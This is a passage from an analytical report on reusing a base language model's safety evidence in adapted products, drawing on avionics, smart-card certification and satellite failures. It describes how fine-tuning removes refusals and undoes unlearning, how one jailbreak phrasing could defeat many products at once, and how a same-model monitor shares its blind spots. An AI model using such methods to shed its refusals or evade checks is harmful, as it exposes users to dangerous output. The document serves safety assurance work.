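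The separation here is partly physical, since the software runs on the chip but can't change its circuits. On a card with several applications, the operating system also keeps them separate from itself. The application under evaluation may not rely on chip features that the chip's laboratory did not evaluate, and the card's laboratory must establish that any unevaluated software on the card can't interfere. This separation is looser than partitioning on an aircraft because the software configures the chip's own defences, so the composite checks are compulsory even if the chip and the application are already certified.

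Common Criteria includes a way to combine two certified products mainly by evaluating how they interact. This method only covers attackers up to the level the 2024 document calls "enhanced-basic", but bank cards and electronic signatures must resist much stronger attackers. To support a strong security claim, the industry therefore tests the whole card by attacking it.

Evidence about a chip can also go out of date even if the chip hasn't changed, because attackers learn new methods. A card's laboratory can rely on the chip's attack report for at most 18 months. If a card has several layers, such as an application on an operating system on a chip, the limit applies to the oldest report in the chain. The certification body can demand a reassessment sooner if attack methods improve sharply. SOGIS's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2015), the template for the attack report, also requires a card's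 laboratory to tell the chip's certifier about any new weakness it finds in the chip. ENISA's *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024) provides the European Union's own version of the method, which the agency last updated in December 2025.

Base models are more like chips than satellite structures in this respect. People keep finding new ways to phrase harmful requests, so a refusal rate measured two years ago may overstate how often a model refuses them now, even if its weights haven't changed.

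### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The avionics and smart-card procedures rest on the same inference, which engineers call assume-guarantee reasoning. Let G be the property that someone wants and A an assumption about the rest of the system:

> Part one: if A holds, then G holds.
>
> Part two: A holds.
>
> Therefore the whole has G.

In the schedule above, G could be that the flight-control monitor finishes in every cycle, and A could be that the monitor gets 15 milliseconds of processor time and no other software writes to its memory. The monitor's developer shows that G follows from A, and the platform's developer shows that A holds. Neither developer needs to know how the other's code works.

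*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025), from DNV, a Norwegian company that assures ships and industrial systems, applies this reasoning to an autonomous ferry. The ferry's motion planner guarantees that the next position and course it chooses will keep the ferry safe. It assumes, among other things, that it receives data on all obstacles and that the steering system carries out its instructions. Separate components guarantee the obstacle data and the steering. A reviewer can check any contract by asking whether its guarantee could fail even though every assumption is true, and any link by asking whether one component could keep its guarantee while the assumption that depends on it is false.

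Combining guarantees needs care when each part depends on the other. Suppose part one guarantees G if A holds, and part two guarantees A if G holds. This doesn't prove that either A or G holds, because both guarantees are also true of a system in which A and G are both false. For example, two programs that each wait for the other's first message both meet their contracts but never start. The usual remedy is to order the steps in time. A and G both hold throughout if A holds at the start, A holding up to any step ensures G up to that step, and G holding up to any step ensures A at the next one.

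Guarantees that hold only most of the time get weaker as they combine. If A holds in 99% of cases, and G holds in 99% of the cases where A does, then G holds in at least 98% overall. With twenty such steps in a row, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 82%. The percentages must also apply to the inputs the parts will give each other, which may differ from those in either part's own tests.

A more basic difficulty is finding an assumption that someone can both state and check. Take the clinical assistant again, and let G be that it refuses at least 99% of a set of harmful requests. The base model's developer has measured this without an adapter, and now needs an assumption about the adapter that preserves it. Here are three candidates:

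- The adapter doesn't lower the refusal rate below 99%. This ensures G, but only because it restates G. To check it, the company has to run the refusal test on the model with its adapter, so it has inherited nothing.
- The adapter's weight changes stay below a certain size. This is the cap on BA from earlier, which is easy to check but doesn't predict what the model will say.
- The adapter's training examples contain nothing harmful. The company can check this at least roughly, but innocent training can weaken refusals too, so G doesn't follow.

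A useful assumption must be strong enough to imply the guarantee and easier to check than the guarantee itself. An assumption of fifteen milliseconds of processor time meets both conditions, but none of these candidate assumptions does when the add-on is an adapter and the guarantee is a refusal rate.

Some assumptions are missing because nobody thought of them. McGeorge and Glomsrud concede in a footnote that showing a system's list of assumptions to be complete takes strong knowledge of the technology, which comes from assuring the whole system. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to save effort by certifying parts separately. The problem is smaller in avionics, where engineers design the platform to limit how applications can interact. With a trained model, they have to discover many of the interactions by testing.

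### Modular safety cases for AI

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A modular safety case gives each part its own argument and connects the parts through contracts. The ferry team adopted this approach after trying to write a single case, which had too many steps and dependencies. Some of the companies involved also didn't want to disclose all their details to each other. The method is practical enough to use now, and DNV used it on the main components of the ferry's navigation system. But those components have separate jobs and exchange data that engineers can describe, such as an obstacle's position.

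General-purpose AI models are harder to fit into this scheme. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer reusable templates for the claims, arguments and evidence in an AI safety case. They also offer patterns for recurring problems, such as updates to a model after release and the lack of an agreed right answer to test against. They try the approach on an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

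These templates make it easier to reuse the form of an argument, but not its evidence. Two companies could fill in the same template for the same base model with different adapters, and one product could be safe and the other not. Lee and colleagues say older safety cases don't transfer easily because developers discover what a model can do after training it, fine-tuning can change its risks, and an outside supplier may update the model without the product's owner having any say. The templates are ready to use, but the software that Lee and colleagues describe for building, checking and registering such cases is mostly a plan.

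Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, take a different approach for machines such as self-driving cars and drones. (A "foundation model" is a large general model of the kind that serves as a base.) They would put contracts around the model rather than rely on it as the trusted core. A vision model that labels an object as a pedestrian, for example, should also give the evidence, the place and time to which the label applies, its uncertainty, and the conditions under which the label is reliable. If those conditions don't hold, it should report "unknown". While the machine is running, a monitor checks the learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified controller if something goes wrong.

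Contracts, monitors and backup controllers are engineering tools that predate today's AI models. How to write a useful contract for a foundation model is less settled. Zheng and colleagues treat such contracts as records of what people assume about a component and expect from it, which aren't formal guarantees on their own. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't provide a finished certification procedure. It lists writing specifications, combining different kinds of evidence, and keeping a certification valid through a system's life among the open problems.

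Still, the clinical company could use the idea in a limited way by adding a separate program that reads each discharge letter and blocks any dose above the hospital's maximum. The claim that no such dose gets out would then depend on the program reading every dose correctly and on every letter passing through it. The adapter would affect this claim only if it changed how the letters express doses, which the company can test for. For example, a program that looks only for milligrams would miss "two tablets with each meal". No simple program of this kind could tell whether the assistant's advice was sound.

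### A checklist for combining parts

The following checks apply to any product built from separately assessed parts. Weak separation between parts doesn't necessarily rule out reuse, as smart cards show, but more of the assurance must then come from testing the whole product.

1. Stated contract: each part's maker has written down what the part guarantees and what it assumes about the others, and someone can check those assumptions without first testing the whole product.
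2. Enforced separation: a known mechanism stops the add-on from affecting the base in ways the contract doesn't allow, even when the add-on is faulty.
3. Fixed version: the evidence names the exact versions and settings in the product, and the parties have agreed which changes, or how much time, will end its validity.
4. Test of the whole: someone has tested the finished product for the properties that depend on more than one part, with deliberate attacks if people are likely to attack it.

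## Stating what the base model's evidence covers, and for which version

The base model's developer is mainly responsible for two checks on that list, the stated contract and the fixed version. The clinical company can't rely on a test unless it knows which model the evaluators ran, how they ran it and what they found. It needs these facts in one document, a statement of evidence, that it can compare line by line with its own product.

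Few developers publish anything so complete. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. All but two had a model card, a short description of the model, and 376 of the cards included something specific to safety. Often this was a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of the tests or the failures observed. Chae and colleagues identified these cards by searching for keywords, some as ordinary as "availability", so the number with usable safety results is probably well below 376.

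### What the statement contains

For the clinical company's base model, an illustrative statement might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Does it still hold with an adapter? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version 2.1, with checksum | Yes, for the base file |
| Numerical precision | 16 bits per weight | Only if the company also runs it at 16 bits |
| Tokenizer | 150,000 entries, with checksum | Only if the company adds no entries |
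| System prompt | Full text attached | Only if the company keeps it |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, one answer per request | Only if the company keeps them |
| Conditions of use | Short questions from the public, in English and French | Only if the product's use is the same |
| Origin | Training data excluded private medical records | Yes, for the base; the adapter needs its own entry |
| Capability limit | Below the danger threshold in biology, even after fine-tuning for the task | Perhaps, if the add-on is milder than what the evaluators tried |
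| Refusals | Refused 96% of 2,000 harmful requests (95% interval: 95% to 97%) | The company must measure this again |
| Not tested | Tools, long documents, other languages | The company must test whatever it uses |

The set-up entries matter even before anyone attaches an adapter. Developers often store weights with fewer bits so that a model fits on a phone, and the rounding slightly alters every layer's output. Apple (2025) compressed its on-device model to 2 bits per weight, then trained adapters to recover some of the lost quality. The model's score still fell by about 4.6% on a multilingual maths test, but rose by 1.5% on a general-knowledge test. Because the changes went in opposite directions, a company can't correct old results by a fixed amount and has to test the compressed model.

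The tokenizer splits text into the units that a model processes. If the clinical company adds drug names to the tokenizer's vocabulary, the model receives sequences that the base model's evaluators never used. The system prompt is the text that a product places before each user's request, and its instructions may account for part of the measured refusal rate.

Sampling settings control how the software picks among possible answers. The temperature T sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model either refuses or complies, and that it refuses 95% of the time at T = 1, or odds of 19 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 19², or 361 to 1, so the refusal rate rises to 99.7%. At T = 2 they drop to √19, or about 4.4 to 1, and the rate falls to 81%. The chance of getting at least one harmful answer also grows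 with repeated attempts, reaching 64% when someone sends the same request 20 times at T = 1.

The developer also needs to name the test set and the human or automated judge that scored the answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that conclusions about how fine-tuning affects safety can change with either choice. Some fine-tuned models gave incoherent replies to harmful requests, and automated judges scored these replies unreliably. If the clinical company used a different judge from the base model's developer, it couldn't tell whether a drop in refusals came from its adapter or from the judge. An interval like the one in the table covers only chance variation, which depends on the sample size, and not differences between judges.

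Chae and colleagues offer a template for such a document, including a notice that its safety findings apply "only to this specific release". They ask anyone who modifies the model to mark which parts remain valid and which need re-evaluation. The minimum they suggest after fine-tuning is a spot-check of the main safety scenarios, which seems too little for a product that doctors will consult about drug doses.

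Some entries, such as the attacks that worked best, are too sensitive to publish. Smart-card makers send the attack report only to the laboratory, and the US Food and Drug Administration's proposed master file for foundation models could serve a similar purpose.

### What keeps a capability score low

A low score on a dangerous task can have several causes, and some withstand further training much better than others. The developer may have trained the model to refuse or to suppress knowledge it still holds, or may have left the dangerous material out of the training data. The model may also be too weak at planning and reasoning to do the task. An add-on developer needs to know which cause applies.

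In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far fine-tuning could raise such scores. They used gpt-oss-120b, whose weights the company was preparing to publish, and assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. When they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its ability on general science questions. They also trained versions on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises with a computer terminal.

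The released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the researchers' rough baseline for human experts, so the zero did not show a lack of knowledge.

Other scores rose less. The fine-tuned model remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a stronger OpenAI model of the time, on only one of the four main biology tests, and by one point. Its hacking scores barely moved. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and trouble with tools. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions stayed below its "High" level in both fields. In biology,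 a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

Fine-tuning can restore suppressed knowledge almost as easily as it removes refusals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making a model "unlearn" something. If so, the clinical company could accidentally undo the protection by fine-tuning on a small set of discharge letters.

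*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that, in one study, filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than methods applied after the main training. How thoroughly the developer filters probably matters a great deal. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets, and Wallace and colleagues saw no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Tse and colleagues point out that even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information that a search tool retrieves.

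For these reasons, Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to judge danger by what a well-resourced user could extract through fine-tuning. Such an evaluation comes close to a qualification margin. The clinical company could rely on the gpt-oss result to the extent that its add-on is milder than what OpenAI tried. A small adapter trained on discharge letters probably is, but one trained on a hospital's unpublished laboratory records might not be, since OpenAI's training sets were fairly small and had gaps. The researchers also used simple tools, and some of their scores were uncertain by several percentage points.

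The result is from August 2025, and better training methods can raise the ceiling even if the weights haven't changed. If AI developers adopted the smart-card industry's 18-month limit, the result would expire in February 2027. Tse and colleagues also propose "delta evaluation triggers", which are changes that require a developer to retest the affected parts, including new training data, new tools and a different method of release.

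### When the base changes beneath its add-ons

All this assumes that the base stays the same, but Apple's on-device language model, which apps can use through the operating system, changes with some system updates. Apple's current developer documentation, *SystemLanguageModel*, lists three versions so far: one for systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. When an update brings a new version to a phone, every app that uses the model gets a new base, whether or not the app's maker has tested the app with it.

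While Apple supported custom adapters, its rule was that they "must be retrained with each new version of the base model". The formula for LoRA shows why. Suppose an update changes a weight matrix from W to W + D. With the old adapter, the product would now use

W + D + (α/r)BA

Training had fitted A and B to W alone, and nobody had tested them with D. If the new matrix has a different shape, the adapter can't be added to it. If the shape is the same, the addition works, and without a separate check the app would run an untested combination with no error message. That check is worthwhile because public adapters don't always match the base model they list.

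A retrained adapter also needs new tests. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* told developers to train an adapter for every version of the toolkit and to set up a standard evaluation, including safety, that they could repeat for each model version. An adapter took up about 160 megabytes, so Apple advised storing the versions on a server and letting each phone download the one that matched.

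In *Adapter Problem*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer replying to alex_und3r suggested that app makers who had relied on custom adapters either use the base models on people's devices or supply a custom model. Supplying the whole model takes more work, but it lets the app maker decide when the base changes.

Apps that specialise the system model with a prompt still depend on Apple's updates. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* describes a retest in which developers record each prompt's output on the old model, compare it with the new model's output, and keep a separate prompt for each version if necessary. The app can then choose a prompt by checking the system version. Apple includes the older model only during the beta period before an update, so developers who haven't saved the old outputs by the end of that period have nothing to compare the new ones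 with.

An update can be better overall and still make a particular product worse. When human graders compared Apple's 2026 on-device model with its 2025 predecessor, they preferred the new answer on 45.6% of prompts and the old one on 23.3%. A product would get worse if its typical requests fell mostly in that 23.3%. The safety filters can change too. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* shows that in February 2026 the company released a new model and also adjusted its guardrails to block less harmless content, so an app maker's earlier refusal test covered neither change.

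### Pinning a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and products send it requests over the internet. A provider may offer a general name that always leads to its newest model, and specific names that each stand for one version. Using a specific name is called version pinning. In Anthropic's documentation for Apple apps, for example, a developer selects Claude Opus 5.5 by name and can also fix the effort level for every request. If the developer doesn't set a level, the service uses a default that differs between models, so changing the model name can also change the effort level.

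Pinning a version gives the clinical company less assurance than holding the weights, because the company can't compute a checksum for a file it never receives. It has to trust the provider not to change the numerical precision or the surrounding filters while keeping the same version name. The provider also decides when to retire a version.

The company can reduce the risk by negotiating advance notice, a description of each change, and a period when both versions are available. If its retest takes six weeks and the provider gives four weeks' notice, the company must either run an untested product for two weeks or switch it off. *Annex XII* of the EU AI Act already lists what the provider of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it, including the versions of relevant software. Companies that sign the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* also commit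 to keeping their documentation up to date, which is useful but doesn't give a customer time to retest.

During the overlap, the company can send the same requests to both versions under the same settings. It should compare individual answers as well as totals, because a small improvement in the total can include new failures. Suppose the old version refuses 960 of 1,000 harmful requests and the new one refuses 965. The new version might refuse 35 requests that the old one answered, but answer 30 that the old one refused, possibly all about sedatives.

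Pinning has a cost of its own, because a company that stays on an old version also keeps its known faults.

### One fault in every product

The Hughes HS-601, later the Boeing 601, was a widely used bus for communications satellites. Each satellite carried two spacecraft control processors, a primary and a backup. On 19 May 1998 the primary failed on PanAmSat's Galaxy IV satellite. The backup had already developed an unnoticed fault, so PanAmSat couldn't regain control and declared the satellite lost the next day.

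Processors also failed that summer on two other satellites of the same type, DBS 1 and Galaxy VII. Furniss (1998) reported that at least two launches of HS-601-based satellites were delayed during the investigation, including that of JC-SAT 6, which moved from 29 July to later in August. Energy Daily's *HS 601 Satellite Launches Ready To Resume* (1998) reported that in August Hughes named electrical shorts involving tin-plated relay switches as the most likely cause of the three failures. Tin plating can grow fine metal whiskers over the years, which can cause a short circuit if they touch another conductor. A test campaign that lasts weeks or months could easily miss a fault that takes years to develop.

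Flight International later counted eight satellites of this type that had lost their primary processor. The eighth was Optus B1, launched in 1992. Of these, Galaxy IV, Galaxy VII and Solidaridad 1 had also lost their backup. (The magazine lists Galaxy IV as "Galaxy 9", apparently by mistake.) A backup processor protects a satellite well against a random defect in the primary, but much less well against a weakness in the design they share. Galaxy VII lost its primary in June 1998 and ran on the backup until that failed in November 2000.

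Hughes had started using better relays several years before the 1998 failures. It couldn't fit them to satellites already in orbit, but it had records of which satellites contained the old part. When Galaxy 3R's processor failed in April 2001, Spaceflight Now's *Design flaw surfaces on PanAmSat's Galaxy 3R* reported that Boeing had already traced the weakness to satellites launched before August 1997. PanAmSat had planned since 1998 to launch four replacements in preparation for such failures.

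The AI equivalent would be a way of phrasing harmful requests that gets past the base model's refusals and also works on the hospital, bank and school products built on it. An adapter might block the phrasing in one product, but nobody could count on that. The HS-601 processors failed one at a time over several years, which gave PanAmSat time to launch spares. But once someone publishes a successful phrasing, other people can use it against every affected product the same day.

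Software is easier to repair than satellites, at least in principle. The provider of a hosted model can correct it for all customers at once. With open weights, as Tse and colleagues note, each product's maker chooses whether to install a fix, and the original developer may not know who those makers are. A register of which products use which base version would help, much as Hughes's parts records did. Whether the model is hosted or open, the corrected version is a new base, so each company has to decide whether to keep a product with a known fault or switch to a base on which its adapter is untested.

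The failed backups also point to a risk in AI products where one model checks another's answers. If the clinical company uses a second copy of the same base model to review each discharge letter, a request that misleads the first copy may well mislead the second.

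## Choosing how the add-on attaches to the base model

Even a complete statement of evidence describes only the base model. How much of it the clinical company can reuse depends on where the company connects its add-on. A program that computes a risk score from the base's results can't alter the answers that the evaluators tested, but an adapter in the base's third layer can alter all of them.

The company can find out what is at risk by tracing the computation. An input x, such as a patient's notes, passes through the base's layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into the next. The activations are written h(x), and the answer the base computes from them is g(h(x)). If the add-on isn't on the path from x to an output, it can't change that output, and no test is needed to show this. Otherwise, someone has to measure its effect.

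### Output modules on a frozen base

A frozen base is one whose weights stay fixed. An output module is a small network that takes h(x) as its input and produces a result of its own. Suppose the company adds two of them. One, m₁, estimates the risk that a patient will return to hospital within a month, and the other, m₂, flags possible drug interactions. The product computes

answer = g(h(x))

risk = m₁(h(x))

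flag = m₂(h(x))

The weights of m₁ appear only in the line for risk. The company can retrain m₁, replace it or train it badly without changing the answer or the flag for a given input, so the refusal rate that the developer measured on the base's answers still applies in full. Satellite engineers can't separate components this completely, because even a camera that works properly adds mass to the structure that holds it.

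The modules still depend on the same base. If its layers turn "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" into nearly the same activations, both modules will make errors on the same patients. Neither module can start until the base has computed the activations it needs. A module that uses up the processor's memory could also crash the whole product, so the company still needs the kind of partitioning that aircraft makers use.

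The argument fails if a module feeds anything back into the shared activations. *SceneMiner* (Aburaddaha, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches driving recordings for dangerous scenes. One pass of 204.5 milliseconds through a model of about 3 billion weights produces tags, a risk score, a code for text searches, and a forecast of how nearby road users will move. The forecasting module also sent its internal results to a shared stage that supplied the other three modules. When the researchers swapped in a stronger forecaster, the tagging score fell by about a third and the risk score's correlation with its target changed sign, even though the tagging and risk modules kept the same weights.

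Aburaddaha and colleagues fixed this by freezing every part of the forecaster that fed the shared stage and initializing its new parts to zero, so that they had no effect at first. That left 102,031 weights to train. In three training runs, the tagging and risk scores stayed within 0.0001 of their original values. A checksum on the frozen modules would have passed both before and after the fix, so the clinical company also needs a diagram of every connection into the shared activations.

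The same reasoning can apply inside a network if the software keeps old and new paths apart. *FLAME* (Han, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for hospital predictions that learns new tasks over time. Each new task adds its own weight changes, which then stay fixed, and the software records the stage at which each task was trained. When it runs an old task, it ignores all later changes, so they can't alter that task's predictions. Earlier changes can still affect a new task, because it runs on the accumulated weights.

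### Filters, instructions and tools

An outside filter checks requests before they reach the base model, or answers before they reach the user. If the filter can only pass or block, every answer that gets through is one the base model would have given without it. The base model's attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests it fulfils) is then an upper limit for the product, and so is its measured limit on dangerous capability. Both limits hold even if the filter breaks and lets everything through.

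Helpfulness doesn't carry over in the same way. A filter that blocks any text about fatal doses could also block the treatment for an overdose, so the company has to measure how often this happens. A filter that rewrites answers differs from one that only blocks them, because it may add something the base would never have written.

Instructions, documents and tool results reach the base as part of its input. The weights stay the same, but the base now computes g(h(c, x)), where c is the added text. Language models typically process each word using all the words before it, so an early instruction can affect how the base processes everything after it. The developer's evidence applies only if its evaluators tested text like c, and they can't have tested the hospital's own documents or everything a search tool might return.

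Even a simple safety instruction can work on one model and barely affect another. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models with LoRA and then added to each request a reminder to behave safely. The attack success rate fell from 23.7% to 11.7% on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, but only from 82.5% to 79.6% on a Mistral model of similar size. At least an instruction is easy to remove, and the developer's evidence applies again once c is empty.

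### How a small adapter can remove a refusal

An adapter sits on the path from the request to the answer. A layer with two inputs and two outputs can show the consequences. Let the layer's weight matrix W be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and let the input be x = (1, 2). The first coordinate might stand for how medical a request sounds and the second for how dangerous it is. Suppose the model refuses when the second coordinate of the layer's output exceeds 1. The base model's output is Wx = (1, 2), so it refuses.

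Now add a rank-one adapter, the smallest kind there is, which adds −1.5 times the first coordinate to the second. With the scaling constant α/r set to 1, the layer gives

(W + BA)x = (1, 2 − 1.5 × 1) = (1, 0.5)

The refusal is lost even though W is the same matrix the evaluators tested. An output module could compute any function of the same activations, and the second coordinate would still be 2.

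Training on harmless examples could produce such an adapter. Suppose the base wrongly refuses a pharmacist's question at (1, 1.2), and the company trains the adapter to answer questions like it. Lowering the danger score of anything medical would fix this but also let through the harmful request at (1, 2). A harmful request in everyday words, at (0, 2), would still be refused. If all the company's harmful test requests used everyday words, it would see no change in the refusal rate.

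Keeping the adapter in a separate file helps with assurance because the software can switch it off for some requests, and the base model then answers them exactly as it did in the developer's tests. The hospital could use the adapter for discharge letters and send general questions to the base model alone.

Merging removes that option. In exact arithmetic, the merged model computes the same function as the base with its adapter active, but rounding can change the output. In one common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. The company should therefore test the merged file it will ship.

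Full fine-tuning changes the whole base model and tends to disturb earlier skills more than adapters do. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained on one task after another forgot much less when more than 95% of their weights were frozen. With 86.5% or 93% frozen, they behaved much more like fully fine-tuned models. These results favour adapters, but only as a tendency. In a run with six tasks, average forgetting was low even though the model forgot one task badly, and an average could hide the loss of a refusal in the same way.

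### Why a limit on the size of the change is too loose

The company could still inherit the base's behaviour if it could prove that a small enough adapter has a small enough effect, which is possible for a single layer. ‖BA‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix BA can stretch an input, and it is 1.5 in the example. The adapter shifts the layer's output by at most ‖BA‖ times the length of the input x. The request (1, 2) has length √5 and a danger score 1 above the threshold, so any adapter with ‖BA‖ below 1/√5, or about 0.447, leaves the refusal in place.

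A real model passes that shift through many more layers, and each can magnify it. If each layer can at most double a difference, thirty layers can multiply it by up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. To guarantee a final shift below 1, the company would have to keep ‖BA‖ under about 0.0000000004, and the model would learn nothing from an adapter that small. The actual shift would usually be far smaller, because a difference rarely points in the direction that every layer stretches most, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

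In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured how loose such limits become by training language models with a cap on how much a change in the input could change the output. A model of 145 million weights with a cap of 10 predicted the next piece of text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the cap rise to 10²⁶⁴, although no activation exceeded 160 in a sample of 393,000 pieces of text. The caps concern changes to the input, but a weight change in an early layer also reaches the later layers as a change in their input.

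A more refined method gives each weight its own safe range. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate these ranges so that every model whose weights stay within them keeps, for example, a minimum accuracy on its original task. After fine-tuning, the software moves any weight outside its range back into it. The minimum then holds whatever data the company used for fine-tuning, which is very close to the inheritance the company wants.

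The calculation gets looser as networks get deeper and wider, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a deep network to end up with almost no room to change. *SafeAdapt* (2026), which applies the method to agents trained by trial and error, notes the same limit. In their language-model experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified only a single layer on top of a frozen model, for tasks such as detecting hate speech. So far, the proof works for language models only with an output module on a frozen base, the arrangement where it is least needed. It covers average accuracy, so a model could remain certified and still fail on a particular request.

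### Disentangled Safety Adapters

If nobody can set a useful bound on an adapter's effects, a designer can try to keep the adapter out of the base model's computation. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025), Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple did this for safety functions. A small side network receives the base model's activations but sends nothing back to it. The side network can classify text as safe or unsafe, or it can adjust the answer.

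To adjust an answer, the side network works on scores. At each step a language model gives every possible next word a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_b stands for the base's scores and z_s for the side network's, the product uses

softmax(λz_b + (1 − λ)z_s)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the base scores a word that begins a harmful answer at 3 and a word that begins a refusal at 1, while the side network scores them at 0 and 4. With only these two words to choose from, the chance of the harmful answer is 88% at λ = 1, 27% at λ = 0.5 and 2% at λ = 0. In the combined design, the classifier first labels the request. The software keeps λ at 1 for requests labelled safe and lowers it for the rest.

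As a classifier, the side network was accurate and added less than 1% to the computing. On a test of spotting unsupported claims in summaries, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best version scored 0.88 with a Qwen model of 7 billion weights. A separate filter about as small as the side network scored 0.61. A separate filter as large as the base model matched the side network's 0.88 but doubled the computing. With Mistral and Gemma models, this larger filter did slightly better than the side network.

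To test the adjusted answers, Krishna and colleagues chose Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training, and compared their method with ordinary LoRA safety training:

| Version | Conversation (MT-Bench, higher is better) | Knowledge (MMLU, higher is better) | Harmful help (StrongREJECT, lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 |
| LoRA safety training | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 |
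| Small side network, on flagged requests | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 |
| Retrained copy of the last two layers, on flagged requests | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 |

The design guarantees that the base's weights stay the same and that requests labelled safe get exactly the base's answers. Only tests can show that the classifier labels requests correctly and that the adjusted answers are safe. For example, the knowledge score fell from 51.20 to 48.69. Most exam questions are harmless, and the side network has no effect at λ = 1, so the drop must come almost entirely from questions that the classifier flagged.

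The clinical company has the opposite problem, because it starts with a safe base and wants to add a skill. If it put a LoRA adapter into the base, the side network would receive activations unlike those it was trained on, and its accuracy could fall as SceneMiner's tagging score did. The company could put the clinical skill in a side network too, but it is hard to get good text from one. Krishna and colleagues' first side network followed instructions poorly. The retrained copy of the last two layers kept more of the base's ability but needed about 6% more computing.

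### SaLoRA

Li and colleagues leave the adapter inside the base and restrict what it can change. They run about 300 harmful requests, with safe replies, through the base and record each layer's outputs. For each layer, they find the 32 directions that account for most of those outputs and store them as the columns of a matrix U. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, that is under 1% of the directions. They then build C = I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by C removes any component along these protected directions.

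C stays fixed while the adapter trains, and the product's layer uses

W' = W + C(BA − B₀A₀)

B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values, so the layer begins identical to the base. Because UᵀC = 0, we have UᵀW'x = UᵀWx, so for the same input to that layer, the output along the protected directions is exactly what the base would have produced. In the two-coordinate example, protecting the second coordinate would cancel the harmful change completely, and the model would still refuse.

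That guarantee covers one layer at a time, but an adapter in an earlier layer can change a later layer's input. Suppose the first layer's adapter leaves the protected second coordinate unchanged but raises the first from 1 to 3, which is within the rule. The next layer has no adapter and subtracts half the first coordinate from the second. In the base, the second coordinate becomes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the model refuses. In the product, it becomes 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the model answers, even though every layer satisfies the rule.

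SaLoRA's protection for a whole model is therefore a matter for tests. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and then sent them harmful requests from the same collection that had supplied the protected directions, though not the same requests. Another model judged the replies. With adapters of rank 16, the attack success rates were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After SaLoRA |
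|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 31.7% |

This is a large improvement on LoRA, and it adds about seven minutes of preparation before three hours of training. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama-2 model on common-sense questions, SaLoRA also answered more correctly than LoRA at the same rank (62.9% against 59.2%). But the Llama-2 models no longer refused everything, and the Mistral model became safer than it had been before fine-tuning. A company that copied each base model's safety figure would have overstated the safety of the fine-tuned Llama-2 models and understated that of the Mistral model.

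Researchers disagree about whether safety occupies directions that can be isolated. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed the parts of the weight change that lay along the directions of the original safety training. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as fast and reduced maths ability less. This isn't a direct test of SaLoRA, because they derived their directions from weight changes, while Li and colleagues used layer outputs. But they also found that harmful and harmless requests produce overlapping activations.

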